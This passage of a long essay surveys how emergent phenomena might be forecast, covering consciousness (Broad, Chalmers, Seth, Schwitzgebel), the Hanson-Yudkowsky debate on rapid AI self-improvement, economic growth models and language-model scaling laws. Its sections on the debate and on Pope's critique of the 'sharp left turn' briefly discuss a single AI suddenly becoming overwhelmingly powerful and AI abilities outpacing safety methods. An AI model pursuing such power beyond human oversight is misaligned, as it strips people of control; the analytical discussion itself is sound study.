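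Broad had allowed for this. He wrote that a law about physical behaviour might always seem emergent only because we don't know enough about microscopic structure or aren't good enough at mathematics. The failure of his chemical examples therefore does not affect step 6. Biologists have since identified many of the proteins in the nose that detect odours and traced their signals into the brain, but Broad had already assumed that his archangel knew all of this.

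In 2023 Brian Lee, Emily Mayhew and colleagues reported a neural network that predicted how people would describe the smells of unfamiliar molecules about as well as a typical member of a trained panel. The network had learned from people's descriptions of how thousands of other molecules smelled. It was in the position of Broad's archangel after someone had told him about smells, so its success is consistent with Broad's argument.

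### Unpredictable from what?

The chemical examples suggest that "unpredictable" describes a gap in someone's knowledge. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, made this into a definition. On their account, a property is emergent only relative to a theory and to a list of facts about the parts that the forecaster may use. They thought that calling an event unpredictable without saying from what was as incomplete as calling a single line parallel.

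Whether a property can be deduced depends as much on the list of permitted facts as on the theory. If the facts about nitrogen include "forms a pungent gas with hydrogen", the smell of ammonia follows, but only because it was already on the list. With a fixed list, a property can be emergent relative to the chemistry of 1850 but not relative to quantum mechanics.

Put in their terms, Broad's claim is that smell is emergent relative to every theory, present or future, that mentions only particles, positions, motions and forces. The claim already covers all such theories, so pointing out that emergence depends on a theory doesn't refute it.

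In a 2006 essay, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished strong from weak emergence in the way most people now do. He called a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He called it weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the lower-level principles, which is a looser test than needing a simulation. Chalmers thought consciousness was the one clear case of strong emergence. To support this, he asked readers to imagine a "zombie", a creature physically identical to a person but with no experience. If the idea contains no contradiction, a complete physical description of a person does not logically imply that the person feels anything.

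Chalmers also suggested that nature contains basic laws connecting physical processes with experiences. A calculator that knew those laws could predict consciousness, so whether the ideal calculator fails depends on whether "every law" includes them. Laplace gave his intelligence only the forces and positions of things. On Chalmers's view, it would lack the laws connecting these to experience, and no amount of computing power could make up for that.

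### How physicalists answer

Physicalists hold that experience is a physical process. Many distrust the zombie argument because people can imagine impossible things. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen. Seth adds that we can learn little about our world by imagining something its laws may rule out.

Seth also compares consciousness with life. Many people once thought that living things needed a special vital force, but this idea faded as biologists learned to explain, predict and control what organisms do. He expects the mystery of consciousness to fade similarly as neuroscientists learn to explain particular features of experience, though he admits that the analogy is imperfect. Chalmers objects that growth, healing and reproduction are things organisms do, so explaining their behaviour left nothing out, but an explanation of behaviour does seem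 to leave out experience. The comparison is a reason for patience, but it doesn't show how anyone would deduce consciousness.

Some physicalists accept that the archangel would learn something from its first sniff of ammonia, but deny that it would learn a new fact. A traveller with a perfect map of a town may still not know where on it she is. She lacks only a way of thinking about one of its places as "here". Similarly, the archangel may already know the smell as a pattern of brain activity, and lack only the way of thinking about it that comes from having it. Broad's remark about sky-blue fits this reply well, since it concerns how people acquire ideas. The reply is less convincing about whether there is any experience at all, because the traveller knows that she is somewhere, while the archangel would not know that ammonia had any smell.

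The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that nothing remains to explain once science has explained everything people do and say about their experiences. Broad's archangel could predict what people say, including that chemists would write "pungent" in their textbooks and that du Bois-Reymond would tell an audience in Leipzig that sensation was inexplicable. An archangel with experiences of its own could reasonably infer from this that humans have them too, but one without any might have no idea what the humans were talking about, unless Dennett is right that there is nothing more to know.

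### Forecasting without deducing

Broad thought his argument still allowed some forecasts of experience. Once people have discovered an emergent law, he wrote, they can use it "like any other" to make predictions, but they have to wait for a first case to learn it from.

Every human forecaster already knows one case of consciousness, their own. A conscious visitor to the young Earth who had the ideal calculator's knowledge could have predicted that animals would one day have brain activity like the visitor's own during pain, and inferred from this that they would feel pain. The inference would be fairly safe for animals built like the visitor. It would be weaker for an octopus and weaker still for a machine, because the visitor would have to know which features of its own brain mattered. Researchers therefore look for markers, which are observable features that reliably accompany consciousness.

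The Israeli scientists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed unlimited associative learning as a behavioural marker of consciousness in their book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019). They began with features that researchers widely associate with consciousness, such as combining sensations into a single scene, holding on to the recent past, valuing some outcomes over others, and distinguishing oneself from the world. They then looked for one ability that would require all of these features, and settled on this form of learning.

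A simple animal can learn to link one signal with one outcome, such as a touch with a shock. An animal with unlimited associative learning has no practical limit on the number of things it can learn by association. A bee with this ability could learn that blue flowers with a lemon scent hold nectar, even if flowers with only the colour or only the scent are empty. It could also link a scent with a reward that arrives after the scent has gone, build on what it had learned to learn something else, and change its behaviour if the nectar turned bitter.

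By this marker, conscious animals include most vertebrates, some arthropods, such as bees, and octopuses and their close relatives. Ginsburg and Jablonka date the first cases to the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. If they are right, consciousness evolved more than once, as problem solving did. Their proposal would also replace the apparently impossible task of forecasting consciousness with the more ordinary one of forecasting flexible learning. Because such learning is so useful, an observer who saw the first animals with nerves could have had some reason to expect it.

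The proposal assumes that the list of features is right, that the learning requires all of them, and that any animal that has them has experiences. Broad's archangel could not deduce the third assumption. The second is also doubtful outside biology, because a short computer program can learn about combinations, bridge delays and build one association on another, and few people think it feels anything. The marker is therefore better evidence about animals, which share ancestors and many brain mechanisms with us, than about machines. Lacking the marker doesn't rule out experience, since an animal that can't learn this way might still feel pain.

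These doubts limit how confident a forecast can be. If a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that flexible learners will evolve, and thinks such learners are 60 per cent likely to be conscious, the probability that conscious learners will evolve is 54 per cent. Better biology could raise the first figure to 100 per cent, but that would raise the probability of conscious learners to only 60 per cent.

### Consciousness from rising complexity

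Shimon Edelman, a psychologist at Cornell University, argues in *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness* (2025) that the processes that tend to make living things more complex also tend to make consciousness more complex.

One of those processes needs only random change, and Edelman illustrates it with strings of three letters, each of them A or B. Two of the eight possible strings, ABA and BAB, never have the same letter twice in a row, while the other six do. If one letter changes at random, ABA and BAB always turn into strings with a repeat, but a string with a repeat turns into one of them only a third of the time. In the long run, the string will have a repeat three quarters of the time, because six of the eight strings have one. Edelman measures complexity here by the kinds of neighbouring pair in each group. The group with repeats has three (AA, BB and mixed),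 and the other has only mixed pairs. So random change usually moves a string into the more complex group or keeps it there.

He applies the same reasoning to experience, which he takes to be a system's ability to distinguish its own internal states. A beginner at wine tasting may distinguish only red from white, while an expert can identify a particular Rioja and its year. On Edelman's theory, the expert's experience is more complex because the expert's brain can tell more states apart. He sees similar growth over evolutionary time, from eyespots that detect only light and shade to visual systems that recognise shapes and colours. He argues that random change is unlikely to reverse this growth because there are more ways to be in the richer condition.

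The argument assumes that being conscious means distinguishing one's own states. Edelman says in a note that he isn't defending this theory, only working out what follows from it. He therefore assumes that consciousness exists and derives only its growth from rising complexity. He also thinks even single-celled organisms arguably have basic awareness. If so, an observer of early cells would already have been observing conscious beings and could have predicted only that their awareness would become richer. If the assumption about consciousness is false, the argument shows only that living things tend to make finer distinctions.

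Even growth in complexity is not guaranteed. The three-letter strings stop getting more complex once they reach their balance, so lasting growth requires the range of possible states to keep expanding. Selection can also reduce complexity, as it did in Spiegelman's test tube. Edelman himself says that people can explain the course of evolution afterwards but generally can't predict it. He proposes testing his ideas on the brain circuits that insects use to recognise odours. Such experiments could show whether learning to tell odours apart gives the circuit more distinct states, but not whether a locust has any experience of smell, the kind of thing Broad's archangel could not deduce.

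### Seth's case for living matter

Anyone who wants to predict conscious machines has to decide whether the right computation is enough for consciousness. Many researchers assume it is, a view known as computational functionalism. Seth argues against this view and suggests that only living things can be conscious.

He starts from the difference between simulating a thing and producing it. A computer can simulate a rainstorm without getting anything wet, but a computer that simulates chess is really playing it, because chess consists of moves that a computer can make. So a simulated brain is certain to be conscious only if consciousness is a computation, which is disputed.

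Defenders of computational functionalism often reply with a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips, each of which sends exactly the signals that the original would have sent. The person behaves as before and reports no change. It seems odd to suppose that consciousness disappeared along the way, so a silicon brain could apparently be conscious.

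Seth doubts that such chips are possible. Neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in too many places to be practical. Some neurons may also fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up inside them, which would tie their signals to their own upkeep. If the chips behaved even slightly differently from the neurons, the person's behaviour might change too, and the thought experiment would no longer be convincing. Seth's objection removes an argument for conscious computers, but it doesn't show that they are impossible.

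Seth's positive argument begins with the theory that the brain constantly predicts the causes of the signals it receives. Some of those signals come from inside the body, and Seth thinks emotions and moods arise from predictions that help keep the body alive. Even single cells work to stay alive, by continually rebuilding the material they are made of. Software can move from one computer to another, but Seth finds no comparable separation in a brain between the process and the material. He concludes that consciousness probably depends on life, though not necessarily on carbon, and accepts that he may be wrong.

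Commentators have criticised Seth's argument on several grounds. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological view of consciousness but thinks that basing it on prediction is probably "a wrong turn". *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, says it is very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on which materials could support consciousness. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. This objection seems the most serious, because if a machine could have those properties without being alive, Seth's reasons would count in favour of that machine being conscious.

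### An argument from aliens

The philosophers Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel accept that replacing neurons with chips would probably fail, but they argue in a 2026 draft that other materials could still support consciousness. What the failure suggests, they say, is that humanlike experience may need humanlike cells. It says little about creatures whose experience is very different from ours. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, use three premises:

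1. At least a thousand species with roughly human abilities to pursue goals, communicate and cooperate exist at some time in the observable universe. That is one for every billion galaxies.
2. Some of these species consist of substantially different chemicals from us. Researchers have found thousands of alternative sets of amino acids that seem to work about as well as the set life on Earth uses. In sulphuric acid, which forms the clouds of Venus, life might also make wide use of silicon.
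3. Some of the chemically different species are conscious. If only 2 per cent of the thousand were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them, so we should assume that the share is higher. And we have no reason to think that only our chemistry will do.

It follows that consciousness can occur in substantially different materials.

Pober and Schwitzgebel support the first premise with a survey in which scientists' median estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. They cite Snyder-Beattie and colleagues for this survey, but those researchers' own calculation suggested that humans may be alone in the observable universe. That calculation depended heavily on its prior, so it doesn't refute the premise, but it shows how uncertain the number of civilisations is.

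The appeal to luck in the third premise faces a problem like the one with Earth's dates. If only 20 of the thousand species are conscious, all 20 will find that they are conscious, and the other 980 will have no experiences, so they can't feel unlucky. We therefore can't infer from our own consciousness how common consciousness is among such species, unless we may treat ourselves as a random choice from all thousand. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, defend treating ourselves this way by defining an observer by its behaviour, so that all thousand species count as observers. Someone who doubts that such behaviour is a sign of consciousness has little reason to accept the definition.

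They have a better argument, which doesn't depend on luck. If two species hunt, plan, teach and mourn equally well, and there is no important difference in how they function, it would be strange for only one to be conscious. Anyone who claims that only our chemistry can produce consciousness should be able to say what the other chemistry prevents.

Even if the argument succeeds, Seth can accept its conclusion. The aliens in it evolved, so they are alive, and he already allows that life without carbon might be conscious. The argument leaves open whether something that isn't alive could be conscious, and its two authors disagree about this. Pober would assume that today's computer chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that other materials can support consciousness, excluding silicon chips without a further argument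 is arbitrary.

### Forecasting conscious machines

Seth lists several things that consciousness might depend on. Each would require a different forecast:

| What consciousness depends on | What a forecaster would have to predict |
|---|---|
| Computation, which comes with enough intelligence | When machines will be intelligent enough |
| A particular kind of computation | When engineers will build it in, perhaps by making information available throughout the system |
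| Computation that only some materials can perform | Suitable hardware, perhaps chips that work more like neurons |
| Physical processes other than computation, such as electric fields or precise timing | Machines that reproduce those processes |
| Living material | Machines that are in some sense alive |

Trends in the abilities of AI systems bear directly only on the first row, which Seth considers implausible. He favours the last row, so he thinks consciousness is unlikely to arise if AI continues on its present course, and more likely if machines come to resemble brains or living things. On Schwitzgebel's view, a forecaster shouldn't rule out consciousness in silicon, but can't infer it from a machine's humanlike conversation.

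Schwitzgebel and Pober explain why with the example of viceroy butterflies, which evolved to look like poisonous monarchs. Viceroys have these colours because predators avoid monarchs, so the colours are poor evidence that viceroys are themselves poisonous. Language models likewise first learn to produce text by matching what people have written. Pain usually explains why a person says "I'm in pain", but when a model produces the same sentence, the human writing it learned from may explain it equally well.

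This doesn't show that the model feels nothing. Later training rewards models for correct answers and completed tasks, which makes them less purely imitative. And a demanding enough imitation might require the capacity being imitated, since the obvious way for a model to behave as if it had a long memory is to have one. But a forecaster can't treat increasingly humanlike talk as progress towards consciousness without a separate reason to think that experience lies behind it.

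Such a forecast would also be hard to check. Two people could agree about all the circuits of a machine to be built in 2040 and everything it will do, see all their predictions come true, and still disagree about whether it is conscious. Machines can now talk, as Butler thought they might, but nobody can yet say whether the conscious machines he imagined have arrived.

Seth points out that there are no reliable tests for consciousness outside humans and perhaps some other animals. Tests of behaviour may not be enough even in principle. According to integrated information theory, one of the leading theories, consciousness depends on how the parts of a system physically affect one another. A network with suitable feedback loops would therefore have some consciousness and one whose signals run only forwards would have none, even if both gave identical answers to every question.

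People's impressions won't settle the matter either. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after one has measured them. Seth expects that some AI systems will likewise keep seeming conscious, even to experts who are convinced they are not.

Researchers can test some of the underlying theories on people, who can report what they experience. For example, experiments could disprove a proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane, described by Seth, that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. But most theories describe how consciousness works in creatures that researchers already believe to be conscious, and don't specify what would be enough to produce it elsewhere. Even a theory that passed every test on humans could be wrong about a machine.

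## Yudkowsky's two observers arguing about the first humans

Someone watching early humans could have forecast their behavior, whatever they felt, and later events would have shown whether the forecast was right. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined two such observers in November 2008, during an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. In *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the observers have seen the whole history of the universe up to the first humans with hand axes and language, but have never seen an intelligence, "including, somehow, themselves". The Skeptic expects past patterns to continue, while the Believer thinks these humans are about to do something new.

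### What the observers predicted

Until then, only evolution had produced complicated machinery such as cells and eyes, and each new piece took hundreds of thousands of years. The Believer expects many brains, building on one another's work, to do it much faster. The Skeptic takes this to mean perhaps 50 per cent faster, in which case brains would need another eight billion years to overtake evolution, and the Sun would swell up before then. This arithmetic is sound if evolution has a head start of four billion years, because brains working at one and a half times its speed would gain half a year on it every year. The Believer means about a thousand times faster, which would cut the wait to four million years.

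The Skeptic has the better evidence. Animals had had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing anything, and a hand axe was crude compared with a dividing cell. Evolution needed enormous numbers of trials to find out which changes helped, and brains had no obvious way to avoid that. They also had no ribosomes, so it was unclear how even clever brains could build anything. The Skeptic also doubts that humans alone would advance rapidly. Chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome and nearly all of their evolutionary history with humans, so the Skeptic argues that if humans turn out to be good at trading ideas, chimpanzees should be 95 per cent as good.

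The Believer's guesses have much less support, but they are still too cautious. The Believer finally dares to predict that in a billion years, when brains have evolved further, they will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. The Saturn V rocket, which had about three million parts, first flew in 1967, less than six years after NASA decided to build it and less than two million years after the first hand axes. The Believer therefore overestimated the wait by a factor of at least 500 and underestimated the number of parts by a factor of about 3,000.

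The Believer also guesses that machines as complicated as cells could appear as little as a million years after the first accurate way of storing information. This guess has not been settled. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and a modern computer chip already has far more transistors than a bacterium has protein molecules, although no chip can build another chip.

The Believer correctly predicted that something new was coming and roughly what it would be, but was hopelessly wrong about when.

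### Why 95 per cent as good was not close

The Skeptic assumes that a small difference between brains will lead to a small difference in what they achieve. The Believer suggests several reasons why it might not. For example, the gains from learning might compound, or a single missing part might make the difference between walking and flying. But the Believer can't say which of these is true.

Yudkowsky soon gave a physical example of such a threshold, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked layers of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th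 layers. With 57 layers, the average was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. A pile with an average of 0.9994 would have looked almost identical, but its reaction would have died out.

Ideas could work in a similar way. Suppose that for every useful trick one generation of humans knows, the next knows 1.05, after allowing for what people forget and what they invent. A group that starts with 100 tricks will have about 8,000 after 90 generations, or a little over 2,000 years. A species 95 per cent as good at this would pass on 0.9975 tricks for each one it knew, and its 100 tricks would dwindle to 80 over the same period. The Skeptic could therefore be right about how similar the two species are and still be wrong about the results by a factor of a hundred.

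These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Fermi could calculate the threshold in advance because physicists had measured how uranium and graphite release and absorb neutrons, but Yudkowsky's observers had no such measurements for early humans. They could have said that a threshold might exist, but not that humans would cross it and chimpanzees would not. Yudkowsky thinks it very difficult to predict which changes will set off a series of others.

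### Possibility and probability

When a reader asked whether the dialogue was just a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed and added, "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He said he wrote it mainly to counter absurdity bias, the tendency to dismiss an idea because it sounds ridiculous, by showing how surprising intelligence would have seemed without hindsight. Another commenter called the dialogue a "brilliant parable on behalf of possibility" but said it had no bearing on probability.

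Yudkowsky concedes slightly too much, because although the dialogue is invented, the events behind it are real. The Believer's precedent is the first replicator, which broke with everything before it. In an earlier post in the debate, Yudkowsky argued that nobody could have foreseen its effects by extending past trends, and admitted that he might have expected it to "hit the walls of the tidal pool and stop". The first replicator and the first humans are counterexamples to the rule that what has never happened never will. Like Butler's story of the cooling Earth, they support the modest conclusion that a lack of precedent doesn't make something impossible.

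The commenter is also a little too strict. Someone who gives an event almost no chance purely because it would be unprecedented should raise that estimate after learning that unprecedented things do happen, though not by much. If the Skeptic had predicted, once every million years since the first brains, that brains would not transform the planet in the next million, the Skeptic would have been right more than 500 times and wrong only at the end. Yudkowsky set his dialogue at the one moment when the Believer wins, and he acknowledged choosing his analogies using knowledge that the analogies themselves don't contain. Another commenter pointed out that it is also much easier to argue that a change is imminent once humans exist.

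To beat the Skeptic's record, the Believer needs a reason to expect more from early humans than from earlier animals with good brains, such as octopuses. One reason in the dialogue is that humans had begun to build on one another's ideas. An observer could have tested this by checking whether each generation made better tools than the last, but the results would have been discouraging, because hand axes changed little in more than a million years.

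### Hanson on how inventions spread

Hanson had a simpler explanation for why chimpanzees were left behind. Useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so when the ancestors of humans evolved key improvements to the brain, chimpanzees could not acquire them. The improvements could spread only as humans spread. Human inventions spread more easily because other people can imitate them or ask how they work. Farmers and industrialists gained an advantage over their neighbours, but many of those neighbours learned to farm and build factories too.

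Hanson therefore asked what would stop future inventions from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would advance mainly by rewriting its own mind, and that people could not install those improvements in their brains. This is a good reason to think humans could fall behind, but it does not explain why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to other AIs, which Hanson asked next. AIs as a group might leave people behind without any one AI dominating the rest. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

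Hanson also had an example in which a Believer would have been wrong. In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build even better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. An observer might have expected the team to keep pulling further ahead, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of users. Yudkowsky thought a mouse was nothing like a larger prefrontal cortex. Even so, to judge the Believer's chances, a forecaster needs cases like Engelbart's to know how often promising loops of improvement stall.

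### Growth rates as a series

Hanson thought the history of economic growth could support a more exact forecast. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he describes the past two million years as three periods, or modes, in which world output doubled at a roughly steady pace. For the time before humans, he uses the size of the largest animal brains instead. In the version of the model he prefers, the figures are as follows:

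| What was growing | Doubling time | When this mode became dominant | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 | 140 times |

The last row is an estimate of where growth was heading. When Hanson revised the paper in 2000, output was doubling about every 15 years because, he argued, the world was in the middle of a slow transition to the industrial mode.

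If another growth mode followed with a similar speed-up, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives a doubling time of between a week and a month, and suggests that machines able to do most human mental work could cause the change. The article starts from the actual doubling time of 15 years and past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, which give a range of three weeks to three months. The article's shorter range therefore seems to come from the 6.3-year doubling time in the fitted model.

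Hanson tested his method on data that stopped at 1900. A simpler model, the sum of four exponential curves, predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry 40 years later. But the Industrial Revolution was well under way by 1900, so neither model had to predict it.

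A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in 1500 who knew the first three rows of the table. Based on the two earlier speed-ups, the forecaster would have expected output in the next mode to double every four to six years. This is close to Hanson's fitted figure, though about three times as fast as actual growth. Output doubled 8.9 times in the hunting mode. If the forecaster had assumed the same number of doublings for the farming mode, they would have put the next transition at around AD 3200, more than a thousand years too late.

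The method's record on dates has not improved. Applied to the hunting and farming modes, it implied that the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed by the time Hanson revised the paper. A comparison with brain growth gave 2072. World output still grows by only about 3 per cent a year, doubling in a little over 20 years.

Three speed-ups are very few to forecast from, and one of them comes from comparing brains with economies. Adding earlier periods doesn't help much, because each addition measures something different. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a later post on Hanson's blog, adds the growth of genomes, and the 2008 article considers the growth of the universe. Hanson also chose them all knowing what came next, as Alexander did with his levels. Hanson himself is cautious about the result. During the debate he gave a probability of between a quarter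 and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before, and in the abstract of a December 2000 version of his paper he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century.

The same history also fits a smooth curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses a model in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, it is

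growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is world output, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly size affects growth. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. If one tenfold increase takes 1,000 years, the next takes about 280 and the one after that about 80. These times shrink so quickly that infinitely many increases fit into 1,400 years, so output becomes infinite on a definite date. Roodman's median estimate for that date is 2047.

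Output can't become infinite, and Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could accelerate or collapse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population is a little over eight billion and is growing more slowly than in 1960.

Both approaches depend on figures for ancient economies that may be little more than guesses. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces one influential set of population estimates, covering 10,000 to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. It also finds that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. A commenter replies that a model with several jumps has more adjustable parameters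 than a smooth curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Growth has sped up in the past, but the record is too poor to show whether to expect another jump.

Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that a trend is a good guide only while its causes stay the same. Computer chips improved at a steady rate for decades while human engineers designed them. If minds that thought a million times faster took over the work, he would expect progress to speed up, but he could not say by how much. He avoids false precision this way, but he can't predict a date.

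### From evolved brains to built ones

Others have used evolution to argue that human-level AI is feasible. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared it to flight, which birds and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the argument in steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it was not extremely hard for evolution.
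3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Step 2 is the weak point because of the observer selection effect, which hides how rarely evolution succeeds.

Shulman and Bostrom think other evidence can partly repair the argument. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved their problem-solving ability separately, so evolving it from a simple nervous system was probably not extremely hard. As for the gap between such animals and humans, Carter's model suggests that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. If, for example, there were five hard steps, ending with humans, and the other four fell at random in the previous 4.5 billion years, the chance that any of those four fell in the last six million is only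 about half of 1 per cent. The Skeptic was therefore probably right that chimpanzees had nearly everything humans needed, though we can't tell from the dates how improbable the last step was.

Engineers might also rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^25 neurons are alive in animals at any time. If each neuron takes 1,000 operations per simulated second, simulating them all for a billion years would take a computer running at 10^37 operations per second one year. Their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10^16, and the largest AI data centres now reach very roughly 10^21.

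Engineers could take shortcuts, such as selecting directly for intelligence instead of for survival, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether these would reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. An estimate that uncertain is almost useless for predicting when engineers might build human-level AI. It also applies only if they copy evolution's method, and developers trained today's language models on human writing instead. The argument is more useful for showing that human-level AI may be feasible. Birds similarly showed that flight was possible, but nobody could have predicted from them that people would build an aeroplane in 1903.

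In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope criticises a different use of the comparison. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that outpaces the methods meant to keep it safe. People who expect one often cite humans, who advanced far faster than evolution could have changed them. Pope explains this by a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, their culture could advance about 100,000 times as fast as their genes.

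On this account, the human brain did not have to improve suddenly. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large model and keep what it learns, rather than training billions of small models and discarding what each one learns. Pope therefore sees no comparable body of lost learning that an AI could begin to retain.

Pope is right that a comparison with evolution is useful only if the same mechanism is at work. But he goes too far in concluding that evolution provides no evidence, because animals could already pass on some of what they learned before humans existed. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their elders, and humpback whales learn songs from one another. We still need to explain why ideas accumulated in only one lineage. If a slight improvement in learning or teaching was enough, that is some evidence that small changes can have large effects wherever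 each advance helps to produce the next.

Pope accepts that AI could still advance very quickly if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data, though he expects a smaller jump than humans got from culture. AI companies already use their models for part of their research. Forecasters can directly study how much this speeds up the work, which should be more informative than any comparison with early humans.

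### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The Skeptic's best question is how brains could make anything without ribosomes. The Believer answers, "They'll think of a way," and the Skeptic complains that this treats brains as "magic fairy dust". But the Believer could hardly have given a better answer. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

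The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody else can now invent the wheel, because the forecaster has just invented it by describing it. Similarly, if the Believer had explained that humans would heat certain rocks until metal flowed out, the Believer would have discovered smelting.

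Popper's argument concerns the content of a discovery, so it leaves room for other forecasts. An ideal calculator outside the world could work out when humans would invent the wheel, although it would then know about wheels before they did. People can also describe what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that an element could sustain a chain reaction if it released two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He didn't know which element would do this, and physicists identified uranium only after the discovery of fission at the end of 1938.

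Yudkowsky has often made a related point about chess. If you could predict every move a grandmaster would make, you could play those moves yourself and would be just as good. You can still predict that the grandmaster will beat you. Chess ratings even provide a probability. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A player with a 400-point advantage should score about 0.91 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Someone who has never learned the rules can make this forecast.

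However, ratings come from earlier games, and humans had not yet competed with evolution at designing complicated machines. The Believer therefore had no record of how much better they might be. "They'll think of a way" would have sounded just as plausible from alchemists who expected to turn lead into gold in a furnace, but none ever succeeded.

The forecaster also has to know what counts as winning. Chess players want checkmate, but the observers had little idea what humans would want once they had better tools. An observer might have predicted from the way early humans lived that they would find more food and survive in colder places, but would have found it much harder to guess that they would build a rocket with three million parts to visit the Moon.

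## Language models: forecasts that can be checked

Yudkowsky wrote both sides of his dialogue already knowing the outcome. People who forecast AI have to make their predictions beforehand, and enough of those predictions can now be checked to show which kinds tend to succeed. Most of them concern language models, programs that learn to predict text.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each usually a word or part of one, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the main stage of training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model (its parameters) so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens people actually wrote. Developers then usually continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers and finished tasks. Any ability to do algebra comes from training rather than from rules a programmer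 wrote, so developers planning a larger model have to guess what it will be able to do.

### Predicting the error

Developers are best at forecasting how well the next model will predict text, which they measure by its loss. They take text the model was not trained on, find the probability *p* it gave to each token before seeing it, and average −ln *p* over all the tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

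In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger models, more text and more computing power. The curve is a power law, as it is for the fitness of Lenski's bacteria, and AI researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this version to the results of more than 400 models:

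*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training text grow. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large both became, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. A 2024 reanalysis corrected the constants but kept the form of the equation.

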